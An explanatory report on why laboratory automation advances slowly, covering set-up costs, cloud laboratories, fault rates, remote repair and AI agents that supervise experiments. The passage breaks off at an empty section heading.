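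People often explain the fall in drug research productivity by saying that the easy drugs have already been found. Scannell and Bosley object that this can be circular, because the fall may be the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find. Their own theory is a more specific version of the idea, in which good tests run out.

The downward trend stopped around 2010. According to Scannell, annual approvals have roughly doubled since then, and productivity has regained only a small part of what it lost. Many of the new drugs are for rare diseases, so each one has fewer potential patients.

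The recovery fits the theory fairly well. Many rare diseases have a simple genetic cause, which lets researchers build a more accurate laboratory test and pick out the patients a drug should help. Genetic methods have done much less for common diseases, where single genes matter less. If this explanation is right, drug companies got some of the benefit of cheap sequencing through better tests.

### Why the two cases turned out differently

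In both cases, speeding up one step left other steps to limit the result. Sequencing was still hugely valuable because the machines measured the order of the bases, which was what biologists wanted to know. More data could also fix most of the machines' errors, since reading the same stretch 30 times reveals most random mistakes. Interpretation was slow, but analysts had accurate data and could return to the same genome when they knew more about what its genes did.

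A drug screen measures how a compound affects a protein, which is only loosely related to whether the compound will help a patient. Repeating the screen makes the measurement more reliable but doesn't strengthen that relationship. If the compound doesn't help patients, the company may not find out until years later, in a clinical trial that costs far more than the screen.

AI companies face a similar problem when they use small training runs to predict what will work in a much larger model. AI agents that can do 100 times as many small runs could speed up research a great deal if those runs predict large-scale results well. Otherwise, most of the extra runs will produce ideas that fail at full scale, where each test takes far more compute.

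## Connecting instruments and setting up each new experiment

A drug screen needs several machines, and somebody has to connect them and set them up for each new procedure. Suppose a company wants to test 10,000 compounds on cancer cells at eight concentrations each. That takes 80,000 wells, or 209 plates of 384 wells. A liquid-handling robot adds the compounds, and the plates go into an incubator for 48 hours. The robot then adds a chemical that shows which cells are alive, the plates incubate for another four hours, and a plate reader measures the result.

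All three machines work automatically, but none can pass a plate to the next. A person would have to carry plates between them more than 800 times, whenever a plate was due, including at night. A laboratory can therefore have every automatic instrument it needs and still be limited by how fast a person moves plates between them.

### Putting one procedure on a robot

A person with a pipette can follow an instruction such as "add 5 microlitres of buffer to each well and mix gently". They watch the liquid enter the tip and slow down if it is thick. For a robot to do the same, an automation engineer has to specify everything the person does without thinking.

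The engineer first breaks the procedure into single movements: pick up a tip, draw 5 microlitres from one position, move to another, release the liquid, throw the tip away.

The engineer next finds the liquid settings, largely by trial and error. These include how fast the robot draws up and releases the liquid, how long it pauses, how much air it blows through the tip at the end, and about a dozen other values. The right settings are harder to find for glycerol than for water. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes a battery-chemistry laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois that used ionic liquids, which are salts in liquid form. These are so thick that the team had to change the robot's flow rates by a factor of about ten, and the right rates also depended on the size of the tip.

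The engineer must also describe the robot's work surface, or deck. Each plate, reservoir and box of tips gets a fixed position, and the software needs the dimensions of each container, such as the height of its rim and the size of its wells. Plates from a different supplier may need a new description. A small error in height can make a tip hit the plate or draw up air. At Argonne, a robot misaligned with a plate's narrow wells once picked up the whole plate.

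An experienced engineer can often set up a familiar kind of procedure in a few hours, but an unusual one may take weeks.

### Joining the instruments in a workcell

To turn the three machines into a workcell, engineers add a robot arm to move the plates. They program the exact positions where the arm picks up and puts down each plate. They also connect each instrument's software to a central program, which can then open the incubator door, start the plate reader and detect when a step has finished.

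The central program also has to schedule the work. Suppose the liquid handler takes 20 minutes to add compounds to one plate in the drug screen, so all 209 plates take about 70 hours. After 48 hours, the first plates are due back for the second chemical, but the liquid handler still has about 65 plates to fill. If it finishes those first, the early plates will incubate for too long. Before the first plate starts, the program therefore has to reserve time for the later steps.

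The Argonne team had a similar problem because its instrument took three to five minutes per measurement, and samples that were changing quickly needed frequent measurements. The team had difficulty following more than ten samples at once unless it staggered them so that only two or three were changing quickly at any time.

Flexible laboratory systems take more work to connect. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs. In the first, engineers build the pumps, reactors and sensors into one compact device, which is fairly easy to control but usually suits only one kind of experiment. In the second, robots carry samples between separate stations. This design makes it easier to add new instruments but requires more sophisticated software, more precise robots and a standard way for the machines to communicate.

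Manufacturers have little reason to provide that standard. *Self-driving labs = infrastructure, not just intelligence*, from the newsletter techpolitik, argues that most of the technology for moving a procedure between laboratories already exists but the incentives are missing. Instrument makers profit when customers can't easily switch to a competitor. A laboratory that makes its equipment compatible with everyone else's pays the full cost and gets only a small part of the benefit.

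Several groups are working on the problem anyway. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is writing standards for self-driving laboratories. *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, by Canty, Bennett and colleagues, lists open-source tools, such as PyLabRobot, that help research groups build their own platforms. In July 2026, Carnegie Mellon University announced in *Carnegie Mellon's AI Science Foundry Selected by NSF* that its foundry will receive up to $20 million over four years from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The foundry is part of a network that will develop shared standards and open software.

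Common standards would make it easier to send commands to different machines, but the machines could still behave differently. Techpolitik gives the example of a material that forms properly in one furnace but not in another, because the two heat up at different rates or contain different gases. Somebody would still have to test the procedure on the second furnace.

### When a set-up pays for itself

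If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends 40 hours setting up a moderately complex procedure, the set-up costs $4,000 no matter how many times the laboratory runs it. Better software might cut the work to one hour, which would cost $100.

| Number of identical runs | Cost per run of a 40-hour set-up | Cost per run of a one-hour set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 | $100 |
| 50 | $80 | $2 |
| 10,000 | $0.40 | $0.01 |

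Even the 40-hour set-up adds only $0.40 per run when spread over 10,000 runs, but it adds $80 per run when spread over 50. For 50 runs, it would often be cheaper to have a person do the work.

More generally, let F be the set-up cost, h the cost of one run by hand and m the cost of one run by machine. Automation pays for itself after this many runs:

F / (h − m)

If the machine saves $20 a run, the 40-hour set-up pays for itself after 200 runs and the one-hour set-up after five. Cutting set-up from 40 hours to one therefore makes it worth automating procedures that a laboratory runs between five and 200 times.

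Automation engineers tend to think they could automate nearly everything in an ordinary biology laboratory given unlimited time. On this view, most procedures stay manual because laboratories run them too rarely to justify setting up the automation. Well-funded start-ups often own a large liquid handler that hardly anyone uses.

The runs also have to be nearly identical, but scientists usually look at a result, change the procedure and try again. Suppose a laboratory does 10,000 runs but changes the procedure after every 100, and each change takes the engineer four hours. The 99 changes add $39,600 to the original $4,000, so the cost per run rises from $0.40 to $4.36. A robot is therefore much better suited to screening one protein against a huge collection of compounds than to a project whose experiments change every week.

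This simplified example leaves out the liquid handler, which might cost $40,000 to $100,000, and the person who monitors it. Even a one-hour set-up would not be worth it for a half-hour procedure that a scientist needs only once.

Drug companies' spending is consistent with the argument that laboratories have few robots because it costs too much to change what the robots do. Jason Kelly, the chief executive of Ginkgo Bioworks, told investors in August 2026 that manual benches account for more than 95% of the $60 billion to $80 billion a year that drug companies spend on laboratory research. He compared workcells to subways, which are fully automatic but only go to fixed stops, and manual benches to cars, which go anywhere but need a driver. A scientist who reads about a new experiment can't have it running on a workcell the next day. Ginkgo gives the same explanation for the shortage of robots,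 but it sells an alternative to both workcells and manual benches, so its figures are best read as rough estimates.

### A battery laboratory where the software was the easy part

Programming can be a small part of the work of setting up an experiment. Robertson and colleagues wanted to find solvents that keep charged molecules stable for a long time in flow batteries, which store energy in liquids. Oxygen destroys many of these molecules, so the whole experiment has to take place without air.

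The team's usual instrument detects the unpaired electrons in the charged molecules. It gives reliable results, but a person has to fill each tube by hand inside a glovebox, a sealed chamber with gloves built into its wall. An earlier study of 15 combinations of ingredients took four months of instrument time.

The team then tried a nuclear magnetic resonance machine with a robot that could handle 120 tubes. The standard caps let air in, and the robot couldn't grip the usual airtight tubes. Staff made their own seals from silicone and melted wax, which they had to apply by hand. The measurements also needed too much human interpretation.

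A third method, gas chromatography, separates the chemicals in a sample so that each can be measured. The sampling needle punctured the vials' seals and air leaked in through the holes, so the team had to keep preparing fresh vials. The team made 500 injections over 50 days.

The fourth method worked. The charged molecules are strongly coloured, so a plate reader can track how fast they break down by measuring how the colour fades. But air seeped through the film covering the first plates, so the team bought another reader and put it in a glovebox with a liquid-handling robot. Most plates are meant for watery biological samples, and some of the battery solvents dissolved the plastic, so the team eventually used expensive glass-coated plates for its final experiments. Solvent also condensed on the seals and distorted the readings, so the team shook the plates, changed the shape of the wells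 and corrected the data.

Once two plate readers let the laboratory test 768 samples a week, the main limit became the supply of chemicals. The study needed about 150 chemicals, and the team had to buy more than half of them, often from small suppliers, and remove the dissolved gas by hand. The AI that chose the experiments found good solvents only two to three times faster than a well-designed random search. Robertson and colleagues conclude that "the digital component is often the easiest part".

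Keeping out air is an unusual requirement, and standard equipment suits most biology better than battery chemistry, so forty hours may be a fair estimate for a routine biological procedure. But better code would not have solved the Argonne team's problem with a tube that the robot couldn't hold, and a forecaster who counted only programming hours would have badly underestimated the team's work.

### Why rare procedures may come last

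Laboratories repeat a few procedures thousands of times and do many others only occasionally. People often call the rare ones the long tail. In February 2026, Carroll, who trained as a plant scientist, gave an example from the first year of his doctorate. He wanted to watch plant cells rebuild their walls, and coconut water contains hormones that help the cells recover. Heavily processed coconut water doesn't work, so he bought a fresh coconut, cracked it open in the laboratory and filtered the water.

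Carroll predicts that laboratories will automate their work one procedure at a time, starting with those they run on a large scale. They will automate most of the long tail of small-scale procedures only when robots can do skilled physical work in general, such as plumbing and electrical repairs, or even later. AI that designs experiments and learns from the results would lower the cost of automation, so laboratories would automate procedures faster, but Carroll expects the order to stay much the same.

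This prediction is about the order in which procedures will be automated, not about what AI will be able to do. Carroll points out that people who predict that AI can't do something have a poor record. The prediction also leaves open how long the gap between the first and last procedures will be. If engineers have to automate rare procedures one by one, the gap could last for decades. If a general-purpose robot could learn any of them from a written description, a large share of them could be automated at once.

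Until then, automating the common procedures moves people to the rare ones. Carroll says that if machines had done all his gene cloning, he would have spent more time at the microscope. Automation could also change which research gets done. Carroll thinks funders and executives already find it easier to support large-scale projects, because a big dataset is easy to explain. As robots make those projects cheaper, the long tail of rare procedures could shrink partly because scientists do less of that work.

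### Cloud laboratories

Laboratories could also share the set-up cost. If 200 laboratories each need the same procedure 50 times, none of them has a good reason to spend $4,000 on automating it. But one facility that serves all 200 would do 10,000 runs, at a set-up cost of $0.40 each. This is the economic case for a cloud laboratory, where customers design experiments on a website and a distant facility carries them out.

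In 2022, The Guardian wrote that two such companies, Emerald and Strateos, in theory offered anyone with a laptop and credit card the equipment of a world-class laboratory. Emerald's Brian Frezza said that its best users did the work of ten ordinary scientists.

Transcriptic, founded in 2012, later merged with the tissue-imaging company 3Scan to form Strateos. In January 2020, the drug company Eli Lilly opened a robotic laboratory in San Diego, which Strateos ran, as part of a $90 million expansion in the city. Lilly wanted to join automated chemistry and biology so that scientists could design, make and test molecules in a continuous cycle.

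In April 2023, Strateos announced that it would concentrate on designing and installing private cloud laboratories at its customers' sites. Some accounts say that the company closed that year, but its announcement described a reorganization and new contracts. Lilly had built the San Diego laboratory to join biology and chemistry. Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly sells Life Sciences Studio lab to Arctoris* reports that Lilly sold most of it in 2024. Arctoris, which does research for other companies, moved the biology equipment to Oxford. Lab Bulletin reports that SpiroChem bought the chemistry equipment.

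Emerald has lasted longer, with a steady staff of about 170 as of early 2026. But people inside its laboratory still do bench work for its customers. According to Lab Manager's *This Lab Allows Scientists to Conduct Experiments Remotely at Any Time*, customers ship their samples and specify the experiment in Emerald's software, and Emerald's staff then carry it out in a highly automated facility.

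Carnegie Mellon also chose Emerald's platform for a $40 million laboratory of its own. Castellanos (2021) reported that the laboratory would have about 200 types of machine and be complete by summer 2022. It had still not opened in January 2023, according to Tradeline's *Carnegie Mellon to Open First-Ever Academic Cloud Lab* (2023). By July 2026, Carnegie Mellon had two cloud laboratories, with more than 80 robotically controlled instruments between them.

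The early cloud laboratories seem to have struggled because they left customers too much to do. Poor robots don't seem to have been the cause, as engineers say the machines have changed little since then. A Transcriptic customer might have to buy an enzyme from another company, ship it to the facility, pay to have it moved into suitable tubes and then write the procedure. When an experiment failed, the customer had to work out from a distance whether the mistake was their own or Transcriptic's.

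Plasmidsaurus, a company that started with a single service, has done much better. Customers mail in a tube containing a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, and receive its sequence. Every customer wants the same procedure, so the company can set it up once and handle the logistics itself. Sharing works less well for experiments that few people need. Canty, Bennett and colleagues note that a central facility may struggle to justify specialized equipment with so few users.

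Public funders are now paying for another attempt. In July 2026, Boston University (2026) announced $20 million from the NSF to help create a national network of cloud laboratories. The same NSF programme is funding Carnegie Mellon.

### Ginkgo's modular carts

Ginkgo tries to make the workcell easier to change. According to Ginkgo Automation's *End-to-end Lab Automation Solutions*, each of its carts holds one instrument, a robot arm and a section of track. Staff join carts so plates can travel between them, and the scheduling software runs several users' procedures at once. Ginkgo Bioworks says that changing an instrument in a traditional system requires a complete redesign, whereas its customers can combine instruments in any number and order.

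Ginkgo Bioworks and Zymergen, a company Ginkgo bought in 2022, had used the carts for years before Ginkgo began selling them in mid-2024, according to R&D World. In March 2026, Ginkgo opened its own cart-based laboratory in Boston, called Nebula, to outside customers. It plans to move all of its research services there and get rid of its traditional benches.

The best test of the carts is how many different procedures they can run, since ordinary workcells already repeat a single procedure well. Index.vn's *Ginkgo Bioworks Q1 2026 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reports that users had submitted more than 100 protocols to Nebula, including more than 30 unique protocols from scientists rather than automation engineers. This is promising because a scientist who can submit a protocol directly doesn't need 40 hours of an engineer's time. But the number is still small compared with the variety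 of work in a large research organization, and a submitted protocol may not produce useful results.

Customers are buying the carts. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory opened a system of 13 in December 2025 and plans to expand it to 97. Ginkgo has also won contracts to build laboratories for four universities, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Caltech. *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo’s New U.S. R&D Site* (Chowdhry, September 2026) reports an order from the drug company Novo.

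Ginkgo Bioworks reported revenue of $20 million for the second quarter of 2026, 48% less than a year earlier. It attributes most of the fall to research programmes it dropped in a restructuring, so the figure is weak evidence about demand for the carts.

Kelly argues that an automated laboratory can run its equipment 168 hours a week, compared with a technician's 40, and fit it into about a third of the space. That saves money only if the laboratory has enough work to fill the extra hours. The carts are expensive, so they mainly suit organizations that already run thousands of experiments. The carts make it cheaper to rearrange instruments, but someone still has to connect each new type. Araceli Biosciences (2026) announced in October that Nebula now included one of its instruments, which photographs cells.

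### Turning written protocols into robot code

Other companies want to reduce the engineer's 40 hours directly. Synthace, founded in 2011, developed a programming language called Antha that lets the same procedure run on liquid handlers from different manufacturers. The software works out the liquid settings and deck layout for each machine.

Briefly Bio, which launched in 2024, uses language models to turn a scientist's written protocol into a complete, structured version. This was first meant to help scientists explain their procedures to automation engineers. The company later added a check that the procedure is physically possible and a way to run it directly on robots. With software from Tetsuwan Scientific, another start-up, a scientist describes the samples, controls and conditions, and the program calculates the volumes, arranges the plates and writes the robot's instructions. The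 scientist can then edit the result.

Ginkgo offers part of this service too. Its EstiMate agent reads a protocol in ordinary language, checks whether Nebula's instruments can run it and quotes a price. The protocol may still need development before it runs. In the protein experiment with GPT-5, Ginkgo's staff wrote the robot protocols.

Language models are well suited to filling in what a written protocol leaves out, such as how fast to mix something "gently". Conventional programs are better for much of the rest, including calculating volumes and arranging plates, because they give the same correct answer every time. Combining the two could plausibly bring the set-up time for many experiments close to one hour.

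There is little public evidence of how much time these products save. A useful test would be to give engineers the same unfamiliar procedures with and without the software, and count the hours until the robot's results matched those of a skilled person. The count should include time at the bench, because software can suggest a flow rate for a thick liquid in seconds, but someone still has to load the liquid, run the robot and check how much comes out. AI research needs no such physical trial, which is one reason its set-up time might fall faster.

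## Faults that automated laboratories cannot clear by themselves

Once engineers have set up a procedure, the machines can usually keep running it until a rack jams, a gripper misses a plate or a program loses contact with an instrument. The work then stops until somebody fixes the fault. Each movement may go wrong very rarely, but an experiment can contain thousands of movements, so rare faults can still determine how long a laboratory runs on its own.

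### How small fault rates add up

Suppose each step works with probability r, and a fault at one step doesn't change the chance of a fault at another. The probability that a run of n steps finishes without help is then:

rⁿ

If each step works 99.9% of the time, a run of 1,000 steps has only about a 37% chance of finishing unaided.

| Chance that each step works | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 6,500 steps |
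|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.15% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 52% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

The last column uses roughly the number of manipulations that a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool made in one eight-day run. A robot that went wrong once in 1,000 manipulations would almost never finish such a run without a fault, and one that went wrong once in 10,000 would do so about half the time.

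Short demonstrations can hide this problem. A robot that is 99% reliable at each step will finish a ten-step procedure unaided about nine times out of ten, but it will almost never finish a 1,000-step procedure unaided.

Real faults tend to cluster more than the formula assumes. A batch of slightly warped plates, for example, may jam the same gripper all day. A fault also needn't end the run if the software detects it and tries again. If a second attempt succeeds nine times out of ten, run-ending faults fall from one in 1,000 steps to one in 10,000, and the chance of finishing 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But trying again doesn't help if the cause is still there, as it would be with a warped plate.

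### How many machines one person can look after

A fault costs little if someone is standing next to the machine. Suppose a laboratory has 20 machines, each of which fails every 10 hours on average and takes 15 minutes to fix. The laboratory has two faults an hour, so fixing them takes up half of one person's time. More generally, for N machines that each run for T hours between faults and take t hours to fix, the share of one person's time is:

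N × t / T

This suggests that one person could look after 40 machines, but would have no spare time. Faults come at random, so a second machine will often stop while the person is still fixing the first. In a standard queueing model where repair times vary widely around the 15-minute average, the average stoppage, including the wait for repair, lasts about 27 minutes with 20 machines and about 79 minutes with 40.

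The person also has to be there to restart the machine, which is expensive at night. A machine that fails every 10 hours on average has only about a 20% chance of running through a 16-hour night without failing. If nobody is there, it will work for about eight of those hours on average. Covering all 168 hours in a week takes more than four people working 40 hours each. That may be worthwhile for 20 machines, but a laboratory with one machine would be paying people mostly to wait.

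If the machines were ten times more reliable, the same person could look after 200 of them, and a single machine would have about an 85% chance of lasting the night. This would save a great deal of labour, but the laboratory would still need that person. A laboratory can therefore keep reducing the hours people work without ever becoming fully automated.

### Measuring how long a laboratory runs without help

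*Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* proposes that researchers report a system's "operational lifetime", meaning how long it can keep doing experiments, both without human help (unassisted) and with people stepping in when needed (assisted). It also proposes that they give each lifetime as a theoretical figure and as one demonstrated in actual runs.

The paper's example is a reactor that carries out chemical reactions in tiny droplets. One of its ingredients went bad within two days, so its demonstrated unassisted lifetime was two days. When somebody made a fresh batch every two days, the reactor could run for up to a month without stopping or needing cleaning, and this was its assisted lifetime. A reader given only the second figure might think the reactor needs no attention for a month.

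Theoretical lifetimes can differ even more from practice. Many systems of this kind could run almost indefinitely if their chemicals never ran out, but most published studies have shown them running for only hours. The paper also gives more weight to the average lifetime across trials than to the longest. This seems right, since a team that reports its longest run may have had several others that ended early.

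### The robot scientist Adam

Adam was an early attempt to automate a whole cycle of research, including the choice of hypotheses. King, Rowland and colleagues (2009), in *The Automation of Science*, used it to look for the unidentified genes behind known yeast enzymes. Software proposed which gene might make each enzyme and designed experiments to test this. Robots took yeast strains from a freezer, grew them in different nutrients and measured their growth at least every half hour. The system had three robot arms, three liquid handlers, three incubators, two plate readers, a centrifuge and a plate washer. It tested 20 hypotheses and found support for 12 that had no previous evidence.

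A technician still had to add supplies to Adam and remove waste from time to time. King, Rowland and colleagues also call its hardware and software "brittle". Adam could run for a few days without intervention, but they advise having a technician nearby. Each experiment could last up to five days, so some might well have lasted longer than Adam could run alone.

Adam could start more than 1,000 experiments a day. The difficult part, its builders explain in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010), was noticing and fixing physical faults. The software compared several copies of each experiment, so it could routinely cope with noise, contamination and gaps in the readings. But people more easily noticed a flawed plate, a faulty instrument or a plate in the wrong position. Sparkes and colleagues did not consider robot scientists cost-effective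 compared with human ones at the time, partly because of servicing and maintenance costs. They expected better hardware and plasticware to reduce the number of physical faults.

### The mobile robotic chemist

Adam's instruments stood inside a fixed enclosure. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that instead moves around an ordinary laboratory and uses the same instruments as people. The robot searched for better photocatalysts, which use light to produce hydrogen from water. In each experiment, it weighed out the solid catalyst, added liquids, put the sample under a light and measured the result.

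The University of Liverpool's *Autonomous robot* reports that the robot did 688 experiments in eight days. It made 319 moves between places in the laboratory, performed 6,500 manipulations, and worked for 172 of the 192 hours. Faults therefore took up at most 20 hours, or about 10% of the time. By the formula above, a robot with even odds of completing 6,500 manipulations without a failure can fail at only about one in 9,400.

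People did much of the work before that run began. Andrew Cooper, one of the robot's developers, told Chemistry World that a year into the project he thought the robot would never be reliable enough. It took another year to get from several failures a day to runs of several days. In Lab Online's *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst*, Benjamin Burger, who built and programmed the robot, says that robustness was the biggest challenge, but that once the failure rate is low enough, the robot makes far fewer mistakes than a person.

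This is evidence that a small team can remove most faults from one procedure in about a year. It doesn't show how long it would take to do the same for the next procedure, since new containers and movements can cause new faults. Cooper didn't expect to remove every fault, and the group was turning to software that would learn from errors and adjust the robot's behaviour.

### Berkeley's A-Lab

The A-Lab makes inorganic materials, such as battery ingredients, from powders. One robot arm prepares the mixtures, a second carries them along a rail to the furnaces, and a third handles the finished samples. Software then uses X-ray measurements to work out which materials have formed.

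The supplement to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest reliability figures. Outside researchers later disputed the paper's claims about new materials. Over a year and a half, the laboratory processed 2,455 samples with an average exception rate of about 3.9%. Mechanical problems, such as an arm failing to pick something up, accounted for 89% of the exceptions. The rest were communication problems, such as a failure to fetch data from the X-ray instrument.

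The 3.9% may be the share of samples that ran into trouble, in which case people had to deal with about 96 exceptions, or one every five or six days. But it may instead be the rate for each task, because the supplement plots exception rates by task, and every sample goes through five tasks. In that case, about 18% of samples would have at least one exception, and there would be nearly one exception a day.

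A fault pauses the affected task until someone intervenes, while the other stations keep working. A turntable can hold a queue of prepared samples, so a short stoppage at the mixing station needn't leave the furnaces idle. For most faults, the software gives the person step-by-step instructions, but rarer ones require the person to make a decision. When a crucible broke, which happened with about 0.5% of the samples (roughly 12), someone had to remove the sample and tell the software it was gone.

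For five materials that the A-Lab had failed to make, people ground the product by hand in a mortar and heated it again after further mixing. One of the five then formed with high purity.

The exception rate generally fell as the team learned what could go wrong and added ways to handle it. But faults still stopped work in June 2026, when Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* described the laboratory at night. The robots can't always reset themselves after a jammed rack, a spilled sample or a missing ingredient. When they can't, a graduate student, probably asleep, gets an email and a Slack message and can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem.

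Faults also lose more experiments as the rest of the laboratory gets faster. According to Scientific American, the A-Lab now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. At that rate, stopping the whole laboratory for eight hours would lose as many experiments as one person completes in 20 working weeks.

### Care, and the limits of one rule per fault

Clearing faults is only part of what people do for these machines. *Automating care by self-maintainability for full laboratory automation* (Ochiai, Tahara-Arai and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "care" for all the human work that supports an automated laboratory. Before an experiment, people turn its aims into instructions for the machines and reserve equipment and chemicals. For instance, they may have to split a 200-microlitre sample into two 100-microlitre portions because of an equipment limit. During and after the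 experiment, they prepare the machines, restock them, watch for errors, fix faults and clean up.

According to Ochiai and colleagues, the need for care limits how varied experiments can be and how many can run at once. This helps explain why automated laboratories mostly do repetitive work.

Engineers could write a rule for each thing that can go wrong, but each rule may suit only one experiment. Ochiai and colleagues give the example of a tube of ethanol that might be in any of several places. An engineer could add a mechanism to check every place, but somebody would have to redevelop it for the next experiment.

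The number of possible rules grows quickly because faults depend on combinations of circumstances. A laboratory with 50 kinds of container, 20 places to put them and 10 operations has 10,000 combinations, without counting differences in what the containers hold. Most will never cause trouble, but engineers can't easily tell in advance which ones will.

The A-Lab's falling exception rate shows that adding rules works if the procedure stays much the same. The team kept seeing the same kinds of fault, so it could handle the most common ones first. A laboratory that changed its experiments every week would keep encountering new ones. The engineering, like the initial set-up, is worthwhile only if the laboratory repeats the procedure often enough.

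Ochiai and colleagues suggest giving the laboratory a more general ability, which they call self-maintainability. Sensors and software would track the equipment, containers and supplies, and work out what to do when something changed. For example, if a robot dropped one of several plates, the system could ask the scientist whether to continue. If the scientist agreed, it would remove the lost plate's remaining steps from the schedule and carry on with the other plates. The design is conceptual, so it offers no evidence yet about how much less care such a laboratory would need.

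### Why hospital laboratories need less attention per result

Hospital laboratories are more automated than most research laboratories. In an essay for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, King, Peter and Courtney write that most clinical analysis, such as blood testing, is fully automated. They are referring to the analysis itself, and they note that in laboratories more generally, technicians and scientists often still bring supplies to the robots and take away the waste.

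Hospitals can also automate the decision to release a result, a practice called autoverification. After an instrument measures the potassium in a blood sample, for example, software applies a series of checks:

- Did the instrument give the right answer for control samples with known concentrations?
- Did it report a problem with this sample, such as a clot or too little blood?
- Is the result inside a range that the laboratory has set in advance?
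- Is it reasonably close to the patient's previous result?

If a result passes the rules, the software sends it to the doctor. Otherwise, the software holds it for a member of staff, who may repeat the test or ask for another sample. Suppose a laboratory produces 5,000 results a day and the rules release 90% of them, leaving 500 for staff to check. Better rules that release 95% would halve the number staff check to 250, while raising automatic releases only from 4,500 to 4,750.

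These rules avoid much of the problem that Ochiai and colleagues describe, because nobody has to list every possible fault. The laboratory only needs to define an ordinary result and send everything else to a person. A clot, a mislabelled tube and a serious illness can all produce a strange reading, and the software doesn't have to distinguish between them.

This works because hospitals run the same tests on similar samples every day and know roughly what the results should be. A self-driving laboratory often has no expected range to check against, especially if it is trying to make something new. An unusually high reading could come from an air bubble or from the best material anyone has made, so a rule that sent every surprising result to a person would also send the discoveries the laboratory is looking for. Research laboratories can still borrow part of the method by including control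 samples of known materials and automatically checking that those give the expected results.

### Clearing faults by remote control

If people must still clear faults, they could do it remotely. The student at the A-Lab can already look through the cameras and send commands. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) tested a system that also lets a person steer the robot arm, using a three-dimensional mouse and a camera on the robot's wrist.

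The researchers staged three faults. In the first, the robot had stopped while moving a glass vial, and the operator had to finish the transfer. In the second, a vial holder was missing, and the operator had to find it and put it in place. In the third, the robot had dropped a vial, and the operator had to pick it up from an awkward angle. Six people with little experience of remote control made 86 attempts in total.

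The experiment compared a single knob that controlled every movement and rotation of the arm with a setup that moved two of the rotations to separate keys. With the separate keys, the success rate rose from 71% to 86% for the interrupted transfer, and by about 6 and 22 percentage points for the other two faults. Operators also finished about 26 seconds sooner on average.

These differences are uncertain because the samples were small. Each mode had 14 attempts at the interrupted transfer, so the increase from 71% to 86% represents two more successes. Even with the better controls, about one attempt in seven failed. A failed attempt could mean hitting something or pushing too hard, which in a working laboratory might turn a short stoppage into an expensive repair.

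Practice seems to help a lot. In a second study, eight people steered the arm around obstacles to line up two markers. Fewer than half of the attempts in the first two rounds succeeded, but all eight succeeded on their sixth try. They took about 77 seconds on average, and about 39 seconds after seeing a demonstration of a route made up of simple movements. Some of that improvement probably came from practice because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the guided attempts always came after the unguided ones.

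Remote control could let one person look after many more machines. In the earlier example, if a repair took 90 seconds instead of 15 minutes, one person could cover 200 machines in half their time, even if the machines were in different cities. But the timed trials didn't include diagnosing the fault, which may take longer than moving the arm. A remote operator also can't refill an empty bottle unless a full one is within the robot's reach. And operators who rarely intervene can lose the skill to do it.

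### Agents that respond to faults

AI agents could take over some of the diagnosis. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, treat failures as unavoidable and say that an agent must decide whether to retry, change the procedure or avoid similar experiments. If a gripper slips, retrying may be enough. If a mixture turns into a gel and clogs a tube, repeating the experiment will clog another tube, but the agent has learned something about which mixtures the equipment can handle.

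*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) presents an agent that supervises experiments. The agent first has a program written for the series of experiments. The program then runs the repetitive cycle of choosing a mixture, testing it and recording the result. A monitoring system filters the program's messages and, when something needs attention, activates the agent, which can then intervene or notify a person. The language model therefore doesn't have to read every routine message over several days.

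One test used a robot that mixes liquids and measures the angle at which a droplet meets a surface. The measurement failed partway through, and the agent found and fixed the problem. It then lowered the angle from 71.4° to 67.8°, just above its target of 65° ± 1°. The agent concluded that the available ingredients probably couldn't reach the target and recommended changing them. In another test, the agent raised the yield of a chemical reaction from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments over five days.

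Before the five-day series could begin, a technician had to certify that the vials were in the right places. The software could check the planned conditions against the robot's reported limits, but it relied on a person to confirm what was on the table.

Guarding against faults sometimes slowed the work. The connection to the droplet robot could not label the robot's replies, so the system ran one experiment at a time to avoid matching a result to the wrong mixture.

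An AI agent can also introduce errors that, unlike a jammed rack, neither stop the work nor send anyone an alert. Möller and colleagues cite an earlier project on catalysts in which people spent 34.7 hours on reasoning over 160 experiments. An AI agent needed about one hour and ran experiments twice as fast, but it made reasoning errors that people found only when they inspected its work.

These agents will probably help most with software faults, where a restart or a corrected line of code may be enough. At the A-Lab, communication problems made up only 11% of exceptions. An agent that fixed all of them but none of the mechanical faults would still have left people to deal with the other 89%. AI research doesn't involve handling physical samples, so the same agent could remove a much larger share of its faults.

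These attempts at recovery are hard to compare because each team chooses its own faults and its own definition of success. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a common test in which researchers deliberately introduce faults and measure how well a laboratory recovers. The test would also count human interventions, so a team couldn't present a run as autonomous if someone had reset the robot. Zhang and colleagues have also designed a system that they hope will recover better from faults, but they have not yet trained its AI model or tested the whole system on real equipment.

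## Planned handoffs between machines and people

An automated laboratory would stop wherever its designers had left a step to a person, even if its machines never failed. People schedule these handoffs in advance, unlike faults, and making the machines more reliable does not reduce the number of handoffs.

### Materials, information and decisions

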